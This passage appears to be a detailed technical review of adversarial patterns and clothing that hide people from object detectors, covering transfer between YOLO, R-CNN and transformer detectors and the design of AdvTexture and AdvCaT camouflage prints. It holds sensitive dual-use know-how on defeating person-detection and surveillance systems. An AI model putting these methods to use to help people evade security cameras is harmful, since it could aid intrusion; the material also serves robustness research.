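| YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and a retrained R50-FPN | **13.4** | 9.0 | **29.8** | 21.1 | 24.2 |

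With the grey patch, which is the control, YOLOv2 has an AP of 48.0. The YOLOv2 pattern lowers this to 10.7. The retrained copy's AP with the same pattern is even lower, at 7.5, so the pattern doesn't depend on one particular set of weights. YOLOv3's AP is 18.1, almost as low as with its own pattern. The YOLOv2 pattern also works on a different family of detectors, cutting R50-FPN's AP from 50.0 with the grey patch to 21.5.

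Transfer in the other direction is much weaker. With the R50-C4 pattern, YOLOv3 still has an AP of 57.6, only 8 points lower than with plain grey.

The YOLOv2 pattern hides people from both versions of Faster R-CNN better than the patterns computed on those detectors, so white-box access evidently doesn't guarantee the strongest pattern. Image size may partly explain this, because Wu and colleagues computed the Faster R-CNN patterns on pictures 250 pixels along the short side and tested them at 800. However, they reported that the smaller pictures gave better results, so the cause may be something else.

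To people, the YOLOv2 pattern looks a little like a crowd with umbrellas, so the group also tested a similar-looking crop from Georges Seurat's painting *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte*. The painting gave an AP of 43.4 against YOLOv2 and 51.6 against R50-FPN, about the same as grey, so the detectors aren't reacting to the resemblance that people see.

### Posters, paper dolls and sweatshirts

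For the first physical test, the group printed ten patterns as posters and photographed people holding them at 15 locations, from two distances and with the poster at two heights. Including control pictures, they took 630 photographs. An attack counted as a success if the detector drew no box for the person, and as a partial success if the box covered less than half of the person. The group kept YOLOv2's usual threshold of zero on the raw scale and set each of the other detectors' thresholds where it best balanced missed people against false alarms.

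Patterns that worked well digitally generally worked well when printed too, but all of them became less effective. R50-FPN was hardly affected. FCOS, a detector that predicts boxes without a preset list of box shapes, was the easiest to fool, although the group had never used it to compute a pattern. The YOLOv2 poster performed poorly upside down, even though its colours and area were unchanged, so the effect depends on the exact arrangement of the pattern.

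To find out why the printed patterns were weaker, Wu and colleagues made paper dolls by printing 20 photographs of people, laying small printed patterns on top and photographing the result. This avoids large-format printing and keeps the people and scenes the same as in a digital test. The dolls evaded detection only slightly better than the posters. The small prints looked faithful to the originals, so the group concluded that most of the loss comes from the camera, through pixelation, compression and automatic processing. That is plausible, but every doll was both printed and photographed, so the test can't fully separate the effects of the two steps.

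The researchers then tested eight sweatshirt designs. Four used the YOLOv2 pattern at two sizes, each with and without mirrored copies to fill the whole shirt. One used a pattern computed with simulated wrinkles, and the other three used patterns computed on more than one detector. The researchers photographed someone wearing each shirt at ten locations, from the front and back at two distances, for a total of 40 pictures per shirt.

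Against YOLOv2, shirts with the YOLOv2 pattern succeeded about 50% of the time, with a margin of error of around 15 percentage points because the test used only 40 pictures. The larger print worked better than the smaller one, and covering the whole shirt with the pattern did not reduce the success rate. Posters easily fooled FCOS, but the shirts worked poorly against it, perhaps because they look more like the clothes in its training pictures.

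The shirts reduced AP more than they reduced the number of detections. When a detector found the wearer, it often drew several partial boxes, which count as errors in AP but still reveal that someone is there.

### Why patterns transfer, and why they fail

Detectors trained on the same pictures probably learn to rely on similar features, so a pattern that disrupts those features in one detector can disrupt them in another. The strong results on retrained copies fit this explanation. Because the detectors share training pictures, not every such test should be called a true black-box test. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* uses the term "gray box" for tests in which the designer knows only the target detector's training data.

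Shared training pictures can't fully explain why the patterns work on other detectors. Wu and colleagues also tested patterns computed on COCO-trained detectors against detectors trained on Pascal VOC, a separate collection. The patterns still worked, and the VOC-trained detectors were easier to fool than the COCO-trained ones.

The patterns also hid things other than people. When the group pasted the "person" pattern onto television sets, AP for televisions fell to 12.4, compared with 61.8 with a grey patch and 75.4 with no patch. The pattern must therefore suppress some features that detectors use for many kinds of object. Wu and colleagues suggested this happens because people appear in photographs alongside almost everything else.

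A pattern can also exploit peculiarities of one detector family that other families don't share. *DePatch* (2024) reports strong transfer within the YOLO family and within the R-CNN family, but not between them. It proposes that this is because R-CNN detectors consider many more candidate boxes, so they have more chances to find the person. This may contribute, but it doesn't explain why the Maryland YOLOv2 pattern did so well against Faster R-CNN.

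Later measurements of transfer between detector families disagree widely. *AdvSerial* tests all-over textures as seen by cameras mounted above head height. A pattern computed on YOLOv5 had a success rate of 87.05% against YOLOv2, while patterns from three YOLO versions reached only 3.81% to 29.90% against Faster R-CNN. Another comparison in the same paper gives its YOLOv2 pattern a success rate of 79.24% against Faster R-CNN, which is hard to reconcile with the lower range.

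Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, reported much stronger transfer. They computed patches on each of eight detectors, seven YOLO models and Faster R-CNN, and tested each detector's patches on all eight using the INRIA photographs. In every combination, AP fell to at most 45% of the detector's normal level. The paper's text and table disagree about which axis shows the attacked detector, so it is unclear from the figures which direction of transfer is easier. The patches were flat squares pasted onto pictures, a much simpler case than a garment seen from above.

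Bayer, Münch and Becker (2024) compared many detectors in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* and found that patches computed on larger models transfer better than those computed on smaller ones.

### Training on several detectors, or on variations of one

Wu and colleagues also tried the remedy that Thys and colleagues had suggested, which was to compute one pattern against an ensemble of several detectors. They added up the detectors' losses without the shifting weights used in Xu and colleagues' min-max method.

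The ensembles in the last two rows of the Maryland table had little benefit. The pattern computed on YOLOv2 and R50-FPN left YOLOv3, which was not used to compute it, with an AP of 39.0, while the pattern computed on YOLOv2 alone lowered it to 18.1. Even the ensemble that included YOLOv3 only lowered it to 29.8. Xu and colleagues had found a similar trade-off when they tried to fool two detectors with one pattern. The Maryland ensembles did better on photographs from VOC and INRIA, where they were the most effective patterns against Faster R-CNN.

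Recent results are more encouraging. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) compares a pattern computed on YOLOv9 with one computed on an ensemble, both designed for clothing seen by thermal cameras. These are digital success rates:

| Detector tested | Pattern from YOLOv9 alone | Pattern from an ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 58.36% | 80.28% |
| YOLO11 | 50.28% | 76.01% |
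| Mask R-CNN | 43.36% | 72.57% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 40.06% | 70.35% |

The gains are largest against the two R-CNN detectors, the ones least like YOLOv9.

Ensembles take more computing, and a designer may not have several suitable detectors. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *T-SEA*, tried to get a similar benefit from one detector. They treated poor transfer as a form of overfitting, the tendency of a model to memorise its training examples instead of learning something general. Here the pattern is what overfits, and the known detector is part of its training data. The group adapted three standard remedies, which together they called a self-ensemble:

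- They varied the photographs with small changes in cropping, colour and rotation.
- They varied the detector by randomly strengthening or weakening some of its internal blocks.
- They covered part of the pattern with a grey square at random, so that no single area became essential. They did this 90% of the time, with a square 40% as wide as the pattern.

The detector variation works on blocks that take an input $z$ and add a correction $F(z)$ to it. The altered block outputs

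$$z + (\beta + \alpha - \beta\alpha)\,F(z)$$

where $\beta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 2. If $\beta = 1$, the bracket equals 1 and the block works normally. If $\beta = 0$, the bracket equals $\alpha$, so the correction can vanish, double or take any value in between. At each step, the pattern faces a slightly different detector.

Huang and colleagues also made two smaller changes to the KU Leuven method. They pasted the patch at a smaller size during optimisation, which favours bold shapes over fine detail, and they stopped the step size from shrinking too early. With YOLOv2 as the known detector, they then tested the patches on seven others, counting each detector's performance on clean pictures as 100%:

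| Patch | Average AP of the seven unseen detectors |
|---|---|
| Plain grey | about 75% |
| KU Leuven patch | 36.46% |
| With the two smaller changes | 16.59% |
| With the self-ensemble as well | 9.16% |

The two modest adjustments account for about 20 of the 27 points gained over the KU Leuven patch. The self-ensemble, which the paper emphasizes most, added only 7 in this test. The Maryland pattern for YOLOv2 scored 59.42% in the same test, worse than the KU Leuven patch, perhaps because Wu and colleagues had computed it on COCO photographs and this test used INRIA.

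The choice of known detector made a large difference even with the full method. Patches made with YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN left the unseen detectors with an average of about 10%, while patches made with the "tiny" versions of YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 left them with more than 40%. That agrees with Bayer and colleagues, although the full-size YOLOv3 did nearly as poorly, at 40.28%.

A T-SEA patch computed on YOLOv5 also remained effective on security camera images, where detectors not used to compute it had an average AP of 19.91%, almost the same as on INRIA. On the more varied COCO photographs, their average AP was 38.87%. The only physical test was a demonstration with the patch on an iPad screen.

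### Newer YOLO versions and UV-Attack

Most of these detectors are now old. *AdvSerial* includes a test of patterns computed on YOLOv2 against the smallest versions of three newer models. The researchers wrapped each pattern around clothing on a 3D model and measured recall, the share of people the detector still found:

| Pattern | YOLOv8n | YOLOv10n | YOLOv12n |
|---|---|---|---|
| KU Leuven patch | 92.00% | 96.65% | 95.43% |
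| Xu and colleagues' T-shirt | 95.62% | 92.83% | 97.14% |
| T-SEA | 95.43% | 97.62% | 94.67% |
| AdvSerial | 63.81% | 67.05% | 92.38% |

The three older patterns had almost no effect on YOLOv2's descendants. The raised camera, which their designers had not planned for, can't be the main reason, because from similar viewpoints the same patterns still had success rates of 46% to 53% against YOLOv2, the detector they were made for, compared with 13% to 17% for plain or random ones. T-SEA's excellent digital transfer among detectors of its own period did not extend to these newer models. Even AdvSerial's own pattern hardly affected YOLOv12n, whose backbone uses attention, the central mechanism in transformers.

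*UV-Attack* (Li, Liang and Xiao, 2025) achieved better results against YOLOv8 with clothing textures computed on a moving 3D model of a person. In its best-known black-box result, a texture computed on Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN, had a 49.5% success rate against YOLOv8. In the same test, Xu and colleagues' T-shirt pattern reached 15.2%, and the strongest earlier texture reached 25.25%.

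The 49.5% comes from a digital test. An attack succeeded if YOLOv8 gave no "person" box with both a confidence above 0.5 and an IoU above 0.1 with the wearer. This is stricter on the attack than the usual IoU limit of 0.5, because a badly placed box still counts as finding the person. But the researchers switched off variation in body pose, both when computing the textures and when testing them, to make the comparison fair to older methods, so the figure doesn't measure how well the texture hides a moving person from YOLOv8. The comparison also has no control garment, so it isn't clear how many of the misses any unusual outfit would have caused.

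A texture computed on YOLOv3 did better against YOLOv8, with a success rate of 58.55%, which again suggests that transfer is easier within a family. But the results aren't consistent. The Fast R-CNN texture succeeded 50.45% of the time against YOLOv3, while the YOLOv3 texture succeeded only 23.26% of the time against Fast R-CNN, the reverse of what Wu and colleagues found.

Li and colleagues also printed the Fast R-CNN texture on long-sleeved tops and trousers. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the clothes had a success rate of 82% against Fast R-CNN, 78% against Mask R-CNN and 65% against Deformable DETR, a transformer detector. The success rate against YOLOv8 depended much more on the threshold.

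*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) compares computed patterns with similar-looking reference patterns, which removes the effect of wearing something odd. It reports that the camouflage-like computed patterns lowered AP by an average of about 37% relative to the reference patterns across several YOLO designs. All these tests use public models, whereas the noRecognition project works with software taken from real cameras.

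### Transformer detectors

Transformer detectors seem harder to fool with patterns computed on other types of detector, but patterns computed on transformers transfer well. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) reports that a DETR-type detector was the most resistant of those tested, and that patches computed on it worked best against three others, including YOLOv5s. *AdvSerial* reports a similar result for Deformable DETR. Patterns computed on that detector had success rates of about 74% against YOLO models, while patterns computed on YOLO models had success rates of 16.19% to 61.90% against it.

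One possible explanation is that when a detector has fewer easy weaknesses, the pattern has to attack features that other detectors also rely on. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* found that patches computed against detectors already trained to resist earlier patches generalised better than ordinary ones, which fits this explanation. A designer who can design a pattern against only one detector might therefore do better with a difficult one.

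The most pessimistic evidence about attacks transferring to transformers comes from Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*. They ran four recent attacks under the same conditions and concluded that modern attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors. The table shows how much OSFD, the attack that transferred best, reduced each detector's average precision, as a share of its normal level. Swin is a transformer used as a backbone, and DINO is a later descendant of DETR.

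| Detector tested | Backbone | Attack computed on YOLOv3 | On Faster R-CNN | On Mask R-CNN with Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | Convolutional | 84.3% | 70.2% | 76.1% |
| DETR | Convolutional | 89.5% | 93.4% | 89.8% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin, small | 85.5% | 77.6% | 99.4% |
| DINO | Swin, large | 27.3% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

The other three attacks reduced DINO's performance by less than 5%. But the conclusion about transformers depends largely on this one detector. DETR, also a transformer detector, lost about 90% of its performance, and Mask R-CNN, which has a transformer backbone, lost more than three quarters. DINO combines both features, but it was also the most accurate detector in the study and had the larger Swin backbone, so its resistance may have other causes. The attack computed on another Swin model reduced its performance most, which suggests that attacks transfer better between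 detectors with the same type of backbone.

This is only indirect evidence about clothing. Winter and colleagues left out physical attacks because printing, light and camera angle are hard to reproduce. They also left out patches because a visible patch can't be compared fairly with faint changes to a whole picture. The attacks they tested make small changes across the entire image, and most compute new ones for each image. A shirt has one fixed pattern and affects only part of the scene, but its colours can be as strong as the printer allows. The benchmark also included no attack designed to make objects vanish, because the researchers found no recent one with public code.

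The results are a good reason to test clothing on detectors like DINO before claiming that it works generally, but they don't show that such clothing would fail against them. In the digital tests in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, the pattern computed on YOLOv9 alone had a success rate of 26.27% against DINO, and the ensemble pattern had a success rate of 70.49%.

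## AdvTexture: a repeating print for every viewing angle

A pattern can't fool a detector unless the camera can see it. Xu and colleagues' T-shirt had a pattern only on the front, and its success rate fell sharply once the wearer turned 30 degrees. In 2022, Hu and colleagues at Tsinghua University introduced AdvTexture, a repeating print for whole garments, designed so that any visible piece of the cloth would lower the detector's scores. In filmed tests against YOLOv2, a T-shirt made from this cloth worked almost perfectly from the front and back but less well from the side.

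### Why tiling a patch over the shirt isn't enough

When someone in a patch shirt turns, the camera captures a slanted, wrinkled fragment of the patch. Hu and colleagues call this the segment-missing problem. Covering the shirt with copies of the patch doesn't solve it, because from most angles the camera captures the right half of one copy next to the left half of another, and the KU Leuven loop optimised only whole patches.

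Hu and colleagues measured the effect in their digital test on the INRIA photographs. The whole KU Leuven patch had cut YOLOv2's average precision (AP) to 0.352. When they tiled the patch and cut out squares of the same size at random positions, the AP was 0.827, not far below the figure for random colours.

Another option is to optimise one large picture and paste a different random piece of it at each step, so that every piece is trained to evade detection. This helped when the picture was 300 pixels wide and the pieces 150, giving an AP of 0.606. With a picture 900 pixels wide, the AP was 0.855, worse than the tiled patch. The larger picture has nine times as many pixels to optimise, and each step improves only a small part of it.

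### A generator for cloth of any size

The group's solution has two stages. The first trains a neural network, the generator, to turn a grid of random numbers into a coloured pattern. The generator is fully convolutional, which means that every layer calculates each output from a small neighbourhood of inputs and uses the same weights at every position. A larger grid therefore produces a larger cloth with the same kind of pattern.

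This means training takes little compute. The group used grids of 9 by 9 cells, with 128 numbers in each cell, to generate patterns 324 pixels wide. Apart from effects at the border, each pattern is equivalent to a piece cut at random from an endless cloth. If the generator reliably produces small pieces that hide people, every piece of a large cloth should hide people too.

The training follows the KU Leuven loop, with spline warps added, but adjusts the generator's weights instead of a patch's colours. It lowers a quantity $U$, which combines the detector's confidence scores with a smoothness term. The aim is to produce patches $\tau$ with probability

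$$p(\tau) = \frac{e^{-U(\tau)}}{Z}$$

so that patches with a low $U$ are the most likely. $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If $q$ is the distribution of patches the generator currently produces, the gap between the two distributions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q[U(\tau)] - H(q) + \log Z$$

The first term is the average of $U$, so lowering it makes the patches better at hiding people. The entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied the patches are. Because it is subtracted, the generator can't close the gap by producing the same patch for every set of random numbers. The last term is constant and drops out.

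Entropy is hard to calculate for images, so Hu and colleagues estimated a substitute. A second network learns to tell whether a patch came from a particular grid of numbers. Training also adjusts the generator to make this easier, which requires different grids to produce clearly different patches.

### Joining the edges of the tile

Cloth generated from a random grid of numbers already works fairly well, but some grids give better patterns than others. The second stage keeps the generator fixed and searches for the best grid. A grid big enough for a whole roll of cloth would have too many numbers to optimise, so the group optimised a 4 by 4 tile and repeated it.

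The repeats have to work at the joins as well as inside each tile. Hu and colleagues ensured this with toroidal cropping, which treats opposite edges of the tile as if they were joined. Joining the left and right edges of a sheet makes a tube, and joining the ends of the tube makes a ring shaped like a doughnut, or torus, which has no edges. For a tile $T$ that is $L$ cells wide and high, a crop starting at row $r$ and column $c$ contains

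$$\text{crop}(a, b) = T\big((r + a) \bmod L,\; (c + b) \bmod L\big)$$

where $a$ and $b$ count rows and columns from the corner of the crop, and "mod $L$" means starting again from 0 after reaching the edge.

Suppose the tile's columns are numbered 0 to 3 and a crop nine cells wide starts at column 3. It contains columns

3, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3.

Columns 3 and 0 are at opposite edges of the tile but next to each other in the crop. A nine-cell crop crosses this join twice wherever it starts, so every step of the optimisation also improves the pattern there. The generator calculates the colours at the join from the numbers on both sides, as it does anywhere else.

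The same trick works directly on pixels, without a generator. If a tile is 300 pixels wide, a 150-pixel crop starting at column 220 takes columns 220 to 299, then columns 0 to 69.

Hu and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately against YOLOv2. Every row below except the last uses randomly cut pieces:

| Pattern pasted on each person | AP |
|---|---|
| Random colours | 0.963 |
| KU Leuven patch, tiled | 0.827 |
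| Toroidal cropping on pixels, no generator | 0.664 |
| Generator with random numbers | 0.470 |
| Generator and toroidal cropping | 0.362 |
| KU Leuven patch, whole | 0.352 |

Random pieces of AdvTexture are thus almost as effective as a complete KU Leuven patch. Most of the improvement comes from the generator. Toroidal cropping on pixels did slightly worse than ordinary random cropping from a picture of the same size (0.664 against 0.606), presumably because the pattern also has to work across the joins between tiles. However, the toroidal tile can be repeated to cover a garment of any size.

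### Turning in front of a camera

The group printed the textures on polyester, and a tailor made the cloth into T-shirts, skirts and dresses. Two men and a woman wore them in the turning test used for Xu and colleagues' pattern, 2 metres from a camera at a height of 1.38 metres. Each person made one video in a laboratory and one on a brick walkway. Taking 32 frames from each video gave 192 test frames per garment.

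An attack succeeded in a frame if no "person" box above the confidence threshold had an IoU of more than 0.5 with a hand-drawn box around the wearer. The researchers averaged the success rate over nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9. This avoids choosing one favourable threshold, but it can hide a complete failure at low ones. If the detector gives the wearer a score of 0.35 in every frame, the attack succeeds at the six thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 and the average success rate is 67%, although a system with a threshold of 0.25 would detect the wearer every time.

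Against YOLOv2, the AdvTexture T-shirt had a mean ASR of 74.3% across all viewing angles, compared with 8.7% for a control shirt in random colours. The ASR was close to 100% from directly in front and behind, so the shirt worked even at low thresholds from those angles. It was lower near 90 and 270 degrees, where the camera sees little of the cloth. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in later all-over clothing, with the same explanation.

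A single KU Leuven patch lost its effect as the wearer turned, and so did Xu and colleagues' pattern. Tiled versions of both had some effect from every angle, but their mean attack success rates stayed below 50% at almost all angles.

The difference is even clearer in average precision over the whole turn. Hu and colleagues report 0.995 for the KU Leuven patch, 1.000 for Xu and colleagues' pattern, 0.952 for the better of the two tiled versions and 0.359 for AdvTexture. In this measure, a low-confidence box around the wearer still counts as a detection if few false boxes score higher. The patch shirts therefore seem to have lowered the detector's scores from some angles without removing its boxes.

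### Garments, distance and image size

The group also compared garments made from the YOLOv2 texture:

| Garment | Mean ASR |
|---|---|
| Random colours | 9.2% |
| Skirt | 28.7% |
| T-shirt | 77.1% |
| Dress | 89.3% |

Hu and colleagues attribute the differences to area, because a dress shows the camera more of the texture. Position may matter too, since a skirt leaves the whole upper body in ordinary clothes. This comparison probably used only the indoor videos, because the T-shirt's figure is higher than the 74.3% above and exactly matches its indoor result. Outdoors, the T-shirt had a mean ASR of 71.4%.

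Distance weakened the effect much more than moving outdoors did. The T-shirt's mean ASR fell from 79.1% at 1.6 metres to 25.7% at 7 metres, and many security cameras film people from more than 7 metres away. The group didn't film a control shirt at these distances, so the 25.7% may include frames in which YOLOv2 would have missed a person in ordinary clothing too.

The size of the person in the image caused a separate problem with YOLOv3, which has three branches for small, medium and large boxes. The medium branch had produced 62.8% of the boxes in the training photographs, so the texture probably became specialised against it. People in the test videos were too large for that branch, so the researchers shrank every frame by half before running YOLOv3, and the mean ASR was then 70.1%. The texture can therefore work when the wearer appears at the right size, but wearers can't control that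 size, because it depends on the camera and changes as they walk.

### One texture against other detectors

Hu and colleagues made a T-shirt for each of four detectors and tested each shirt on six detectors. Mask R-CNN and Cascade Mask R-CNN are extensions of Faster R-CNN, and RetinaNet is a single-stage detector. The figures are mean ASRs, and bold marks the detector used to compute each shirt's texture.

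| T-shirt computed on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | RetinaNet | Cascade Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | **74.3%** | 52.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.2% | 0.0% |
| YOLOv3 | 51.8% | **70.1%** | 1.4% | 3.7% | 45.3% | 0.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.7% | 23.7% | **93.0%** | 84.8% | 90.0% | 69.5% |
| Mask R-CNN | 54.7% | 35.9% | 87.3% | **85.5%** | 83.8% | 57.5% |

The YOLOv2 shirt had no effect on Faster R-CNN, which detected the wearer in all 192 frames even at a threshold of 0.9, although a YOLOv2 pattern had transferred well to Faster R-CNN in the Maryland study's digital tests. Someone who doesn't know which detector is in use would do better with the Faster R-CNN shirt, which had a mean ASR above 60% on every detector except YOLOv3.

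### Boxes in the wrong place

A later test by a team with some of the same researchers makes the Faster R-CNN results look less impressive. In a 2023 paper on camouflage-like clothing, Hu and colleagues put several patterns on a 3D model of a person and varied the IoU a box needed to count as a detection, keeping the confidence threshold at 0.5.

| Minimum IoU for a detection | AdvTexture | KU Leuven patch, tiled | Random colours |
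|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.98% | 85.97% | 0.17% |
| 0.3 | 87.05% | 75.80% | 0.13% |
| 0.1 | 21.73% | 72.27% | 0.13% |
| 0.01 | 1.44% | 69.33% | 0.13% |

In more than 98% of the images, Faster R-CNN still drew a confident "person" box that overlapped the AdvTexture wearer, but the box had the wrong size or position. Suppose the wearer fills an area of 60 by 180 pixels, and the detector draws a box of 50 by 60 pixels around the chest. The IoU is 3,000 divided by 10,800, or 0.28. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, this counts as a successful attack, but an intruder alarm would still go off.

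A limit of 0.5 makes sense for photographs of crowds, where a looser limit could count a box around the wrong person as a correct detection. In Hu and colleagues' videos, where one person turns in front of the camera, it probably made AdvTexture look more effective than it was. We don't know how much of the 93.0% on Faster R-CNN came from misplaced boxes, because the 2023 test was digital.

The problem seems to depend on the detector. Zhou and colleagues tested AdvTexture against YOLOv3 in simulated walking videos, and its success rate fell only from 82.3% to 76.9% when they lowered the IoU threshold from 0.5 to 0.01.

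### How the cloth looks to people

AdvTexture is also very conspicuous. For the 2023 paper, 93 people rated pictures of eight T-shirts from 1 (not natural at all) to 7 (very natural). The two AdvTexture shirts scored lowest, averaging 1.72 and 1.69, while an ordinary patterned shirt averaged 6.08. The single-patch designs from KU Leuven and from Xu and colleagues scored only slightly higher than AdvTexture, at 2.05 and 1.75.

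Repetition makes an adversarial print harder to disguise. Hu and colleagues point out that a patch resembling a dog's head looks normal on the front of a T-shirt but strange when repeated all over it. This led them to develop AdvCaT, a texture that imitates ordinary camouflage.

### AdvTexture as a baseline

Later studies often use AdvTexture as a baseline, but their results vary widely. Zhou and colleagues tested it in simulated videos where the camera looks down on someone walking. They counted a frame as a success if YOLOv3's score for the wearer was below 0.3 or the box's IoU was below 0.1. AdvTexture succeeded in 80.7% of frames on average, about twice AdvCaT's 40.8%, but YOLOv3 missed the wearer for the entire video in only 36.8% of cases.

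The texture's success rate hardly changed between simulated denim, cotton and chiffon. It rose from 67.1% with the camera 40 degrees above the horizontal to 91.7% at 70 degrees. The print probably doesn't account for all of that rise, because the weakest attack in the comparison also went from 7.3% to 52.5%, and Zhou and colleagues included no ordinary clothes as a control. The texture transferred to other detectors much better than in the original filmed tests, though unevenly, with success rates of 55.0% against YOLOv8 and 86.3% against Deformable DETR.

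A table in *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) lists two very different attack success rates for AdvTexture against YOLOv5, both from digital tests on a 3D model in a T-shirt and trousers. In the standard comparison, AdvTexture scored 39.1%, against 12.8% for random camouflage. When the researchers repeated the pattern over the whole outfit, it scored 96.9%, almost equal to the 97.5% of their own design.

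The higher figure is fairer because AdvTexture was made to cover whole garments, but Wang and colleagues list only the standard version in their distance and angle tests. That version had an ASR of 48.9% from the front and 45.6% at 90 degrees, where random camouflage reached 49.3%.

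## AdvCaT and AdvTiles: patterns that look like ordinary camouflage

A garment that hides its wearer from software is of limited use if it attracts people's attention. Designers can make a pattern look more ordinary by restricting its shapes and colours, but the patterns that remain usually hide people less well. *MVPatch* (2023) measured this trade-off on patches designed to fool YOLO detectors. Giving more weight to a natural appearance raised the patches' naturalness score from 35.59 to 81.01, but the detectors also found people more accurately.

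Early attempts used image generators. Hu and Kung (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic pictures, and searched its output for pictures that also fool a detector. Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, did the same with diffusion models, which build a picture by gradually removing noise. In a test on real T-shirts, *DAP* found that the detector still detected the wearer of a GAN patch in 42.77% of cases, compared with 8.33% for the DAP patch.

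Claims of a natural appearance have become more common. Li (2023) counted them in 7 of 22 pre-2020 papers on physical attacks and in 13 of 26 later ones, although some of these papers report no test of the claim.

AdvCaT (adversarial camouflage texture), a 2023 design by Hu and colleagues, avoids the odd look of a repeated picture by imitating digital camouflage, a pattern people already wear. Digital camouflage has irregular blotches made of small rectangles in a few fixed colours.

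### Drawing blotches with a Voronoi diagram

A Voronoi diagram divides a surface into polygons by assigning every location to the nearest of a set of control points. In AdvCaT, each colour has its own control points, and neighbouring polygons of the same colour merge into blotches. Moving the control points reshapes the blotches without adding new colours.

This rule is hard to optimise because a small movement of a control point leaves almost every pixel exactly as it was. The detector's score barely changes, so the computer can't tell which way to move the point. Hu and colleagues therefore gave each pixel a probability for each colour:

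$$w_i(x) = \sum_{j} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - b_{ij} \rVert}{\alpha}\right), \qquad p_i(x) = \frac{w_i(x)}{\sum_k w_k(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the pixel's position, $b_{ij}$ is the $j$-th control point of colour $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how far a control point's influence reaches. If $\alpha$ is very small, the pixel gets the colour of its nearest control point, as in an ordinary Voronoi diagram.

### Choosing a colour with the Gumbel-softmax trick

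Each pixel needs a single colour, because mixing the colours in proportion to these probabilities would produce muddy shades instead of camouflage. The choice must also respond smoothly when a control point moves. The Gumbel-softmax trick makes both possible.

For each colour, the program takes a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1, calculates $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, and adds it to $\log p_i$. If the colour with the highest total wins, colour $i$ wins with probability $p_i$. During optimisation, the program replaces this winner-takes-all rule with shares:

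$$s_i = \frac{\exp\big((g_i + \log p_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((g_k + \log p_k)/\tau\big)}$$

The pixel's colour is a mixture of colours in these shares. The temperature $\tau$, which Hu and colleagues set to 0.3, controls how close the mixture is to a single colour.

Take an invented pixel with three possible colours, two control points for each colour, and $\alpha$ equal to 1 cm:

| | Green | Brown | Black |
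|---|---|---|---|
| Distances to control points | 1 and 3 cm | 1.5 and 2.5 cm | 2 and 4 cm |
| Weight $w_i$ | 0.418 | 0.305 | 0.154 |
| Probability $p_i$ | 0.477 | 0.348 | 0.175 |
| Random number $u_i$ | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| $g_i$ | −0.186 | 1.031 | 0.367 |
| $g_i + \log p_i$ | −0.927 | −0.024 | −1.375 |
| Share $s_i$ | 4.7% | 94.3% | 1.0% |

Green was the most likely colour, but brown won this draw, so the pixel is almost pure brown. If the nearest green control point moves from 1 cm away to 0.5 cm, green's share rises to 18.0% and brown's falls to 81.1%. The winner-takes-all rule would make the pixel brown in both cases, but with shares its colour changes slightly, and the detector's response shows whether more green there would help hide the wearer. For the finished cloth, the program returns to the winner-takes-all rule, so every pixel has one of the fixed colours.

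Hu and colleagues also let the optimisation adjust the random numbers themselves:

$$u_i = (1 - \lambda)\,u_i^{\text{fixed}} + \lambda\,u_i^{\text{trained}}$$

When the setting $\lambda$ is 0, only the control points can change. At $\lambda = 1$, the optimisation can give almost any pixel any of the colours, whatever the blotches around it. Raising $\lambda$ increased the ASR but made the result look less like camouflage, and the group settled on 0.7. Another term in the loss pushes control points of the same colour apart, which keeps the blotches from becoming too small.

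The shapes and colours have to be optimised together. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* optimised the positions of 256 control points with fixed sets of colours, then repainted the patterns in other sets. The repainted patterns worked no better than random ones. Changing a single colour usually weakened the pattern less, although lightening one dark green raised the detector's average precision by about 0.17. Hu and colleagues got digital success rates above 97% with several colour combinations, but they optimised a new pattern for each. A designer can therefore choose the colours freely at the start but can't swap them later. Fading in the wash might also make such a garment less effective, though neither study tested this.

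### Fitting the pattern to a body

Hu and colleagues optimised AdvCaT on a 3D model of a person in a T-shirt and trousers. The model's surface is a mesh of small triangles, and a flat image called a UV map holds the colours. They laid out this map like a sewing pattern, with separate pieces for the front, back and sleeves. Each piece keeps its true proportions, so a tailor can print the pieces, cut them out and sew them together.

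This layout causes errors when the program imitates shifting cloth. The bottom-left corner of the shirt's front joins the bottom-right corner of its back, but they are far apart on the map. If the program shifts the colours across the map, a piece can pick up colours from the gaps between pieces or from an unrelated piece. In one example, orange from the back appeared on the sleeves.

The group's solution was a second map, the topologically plausible projection, in which points that are neighbours on the garment are also neighbours on the map. The program makes it by "zipping" the pieces together. It gradually pulls matching points along the seams towards each other, while every triangle resists like a spring, and it limits each step so that no triangle flips over. The zipped map distorts lengths too much for printing, so the program uses both maps. For each visible pixel of the clothes,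 it does the following:

1. Find the matching point on the sewing-pattern map.
2. Find the same point on the zipped map.
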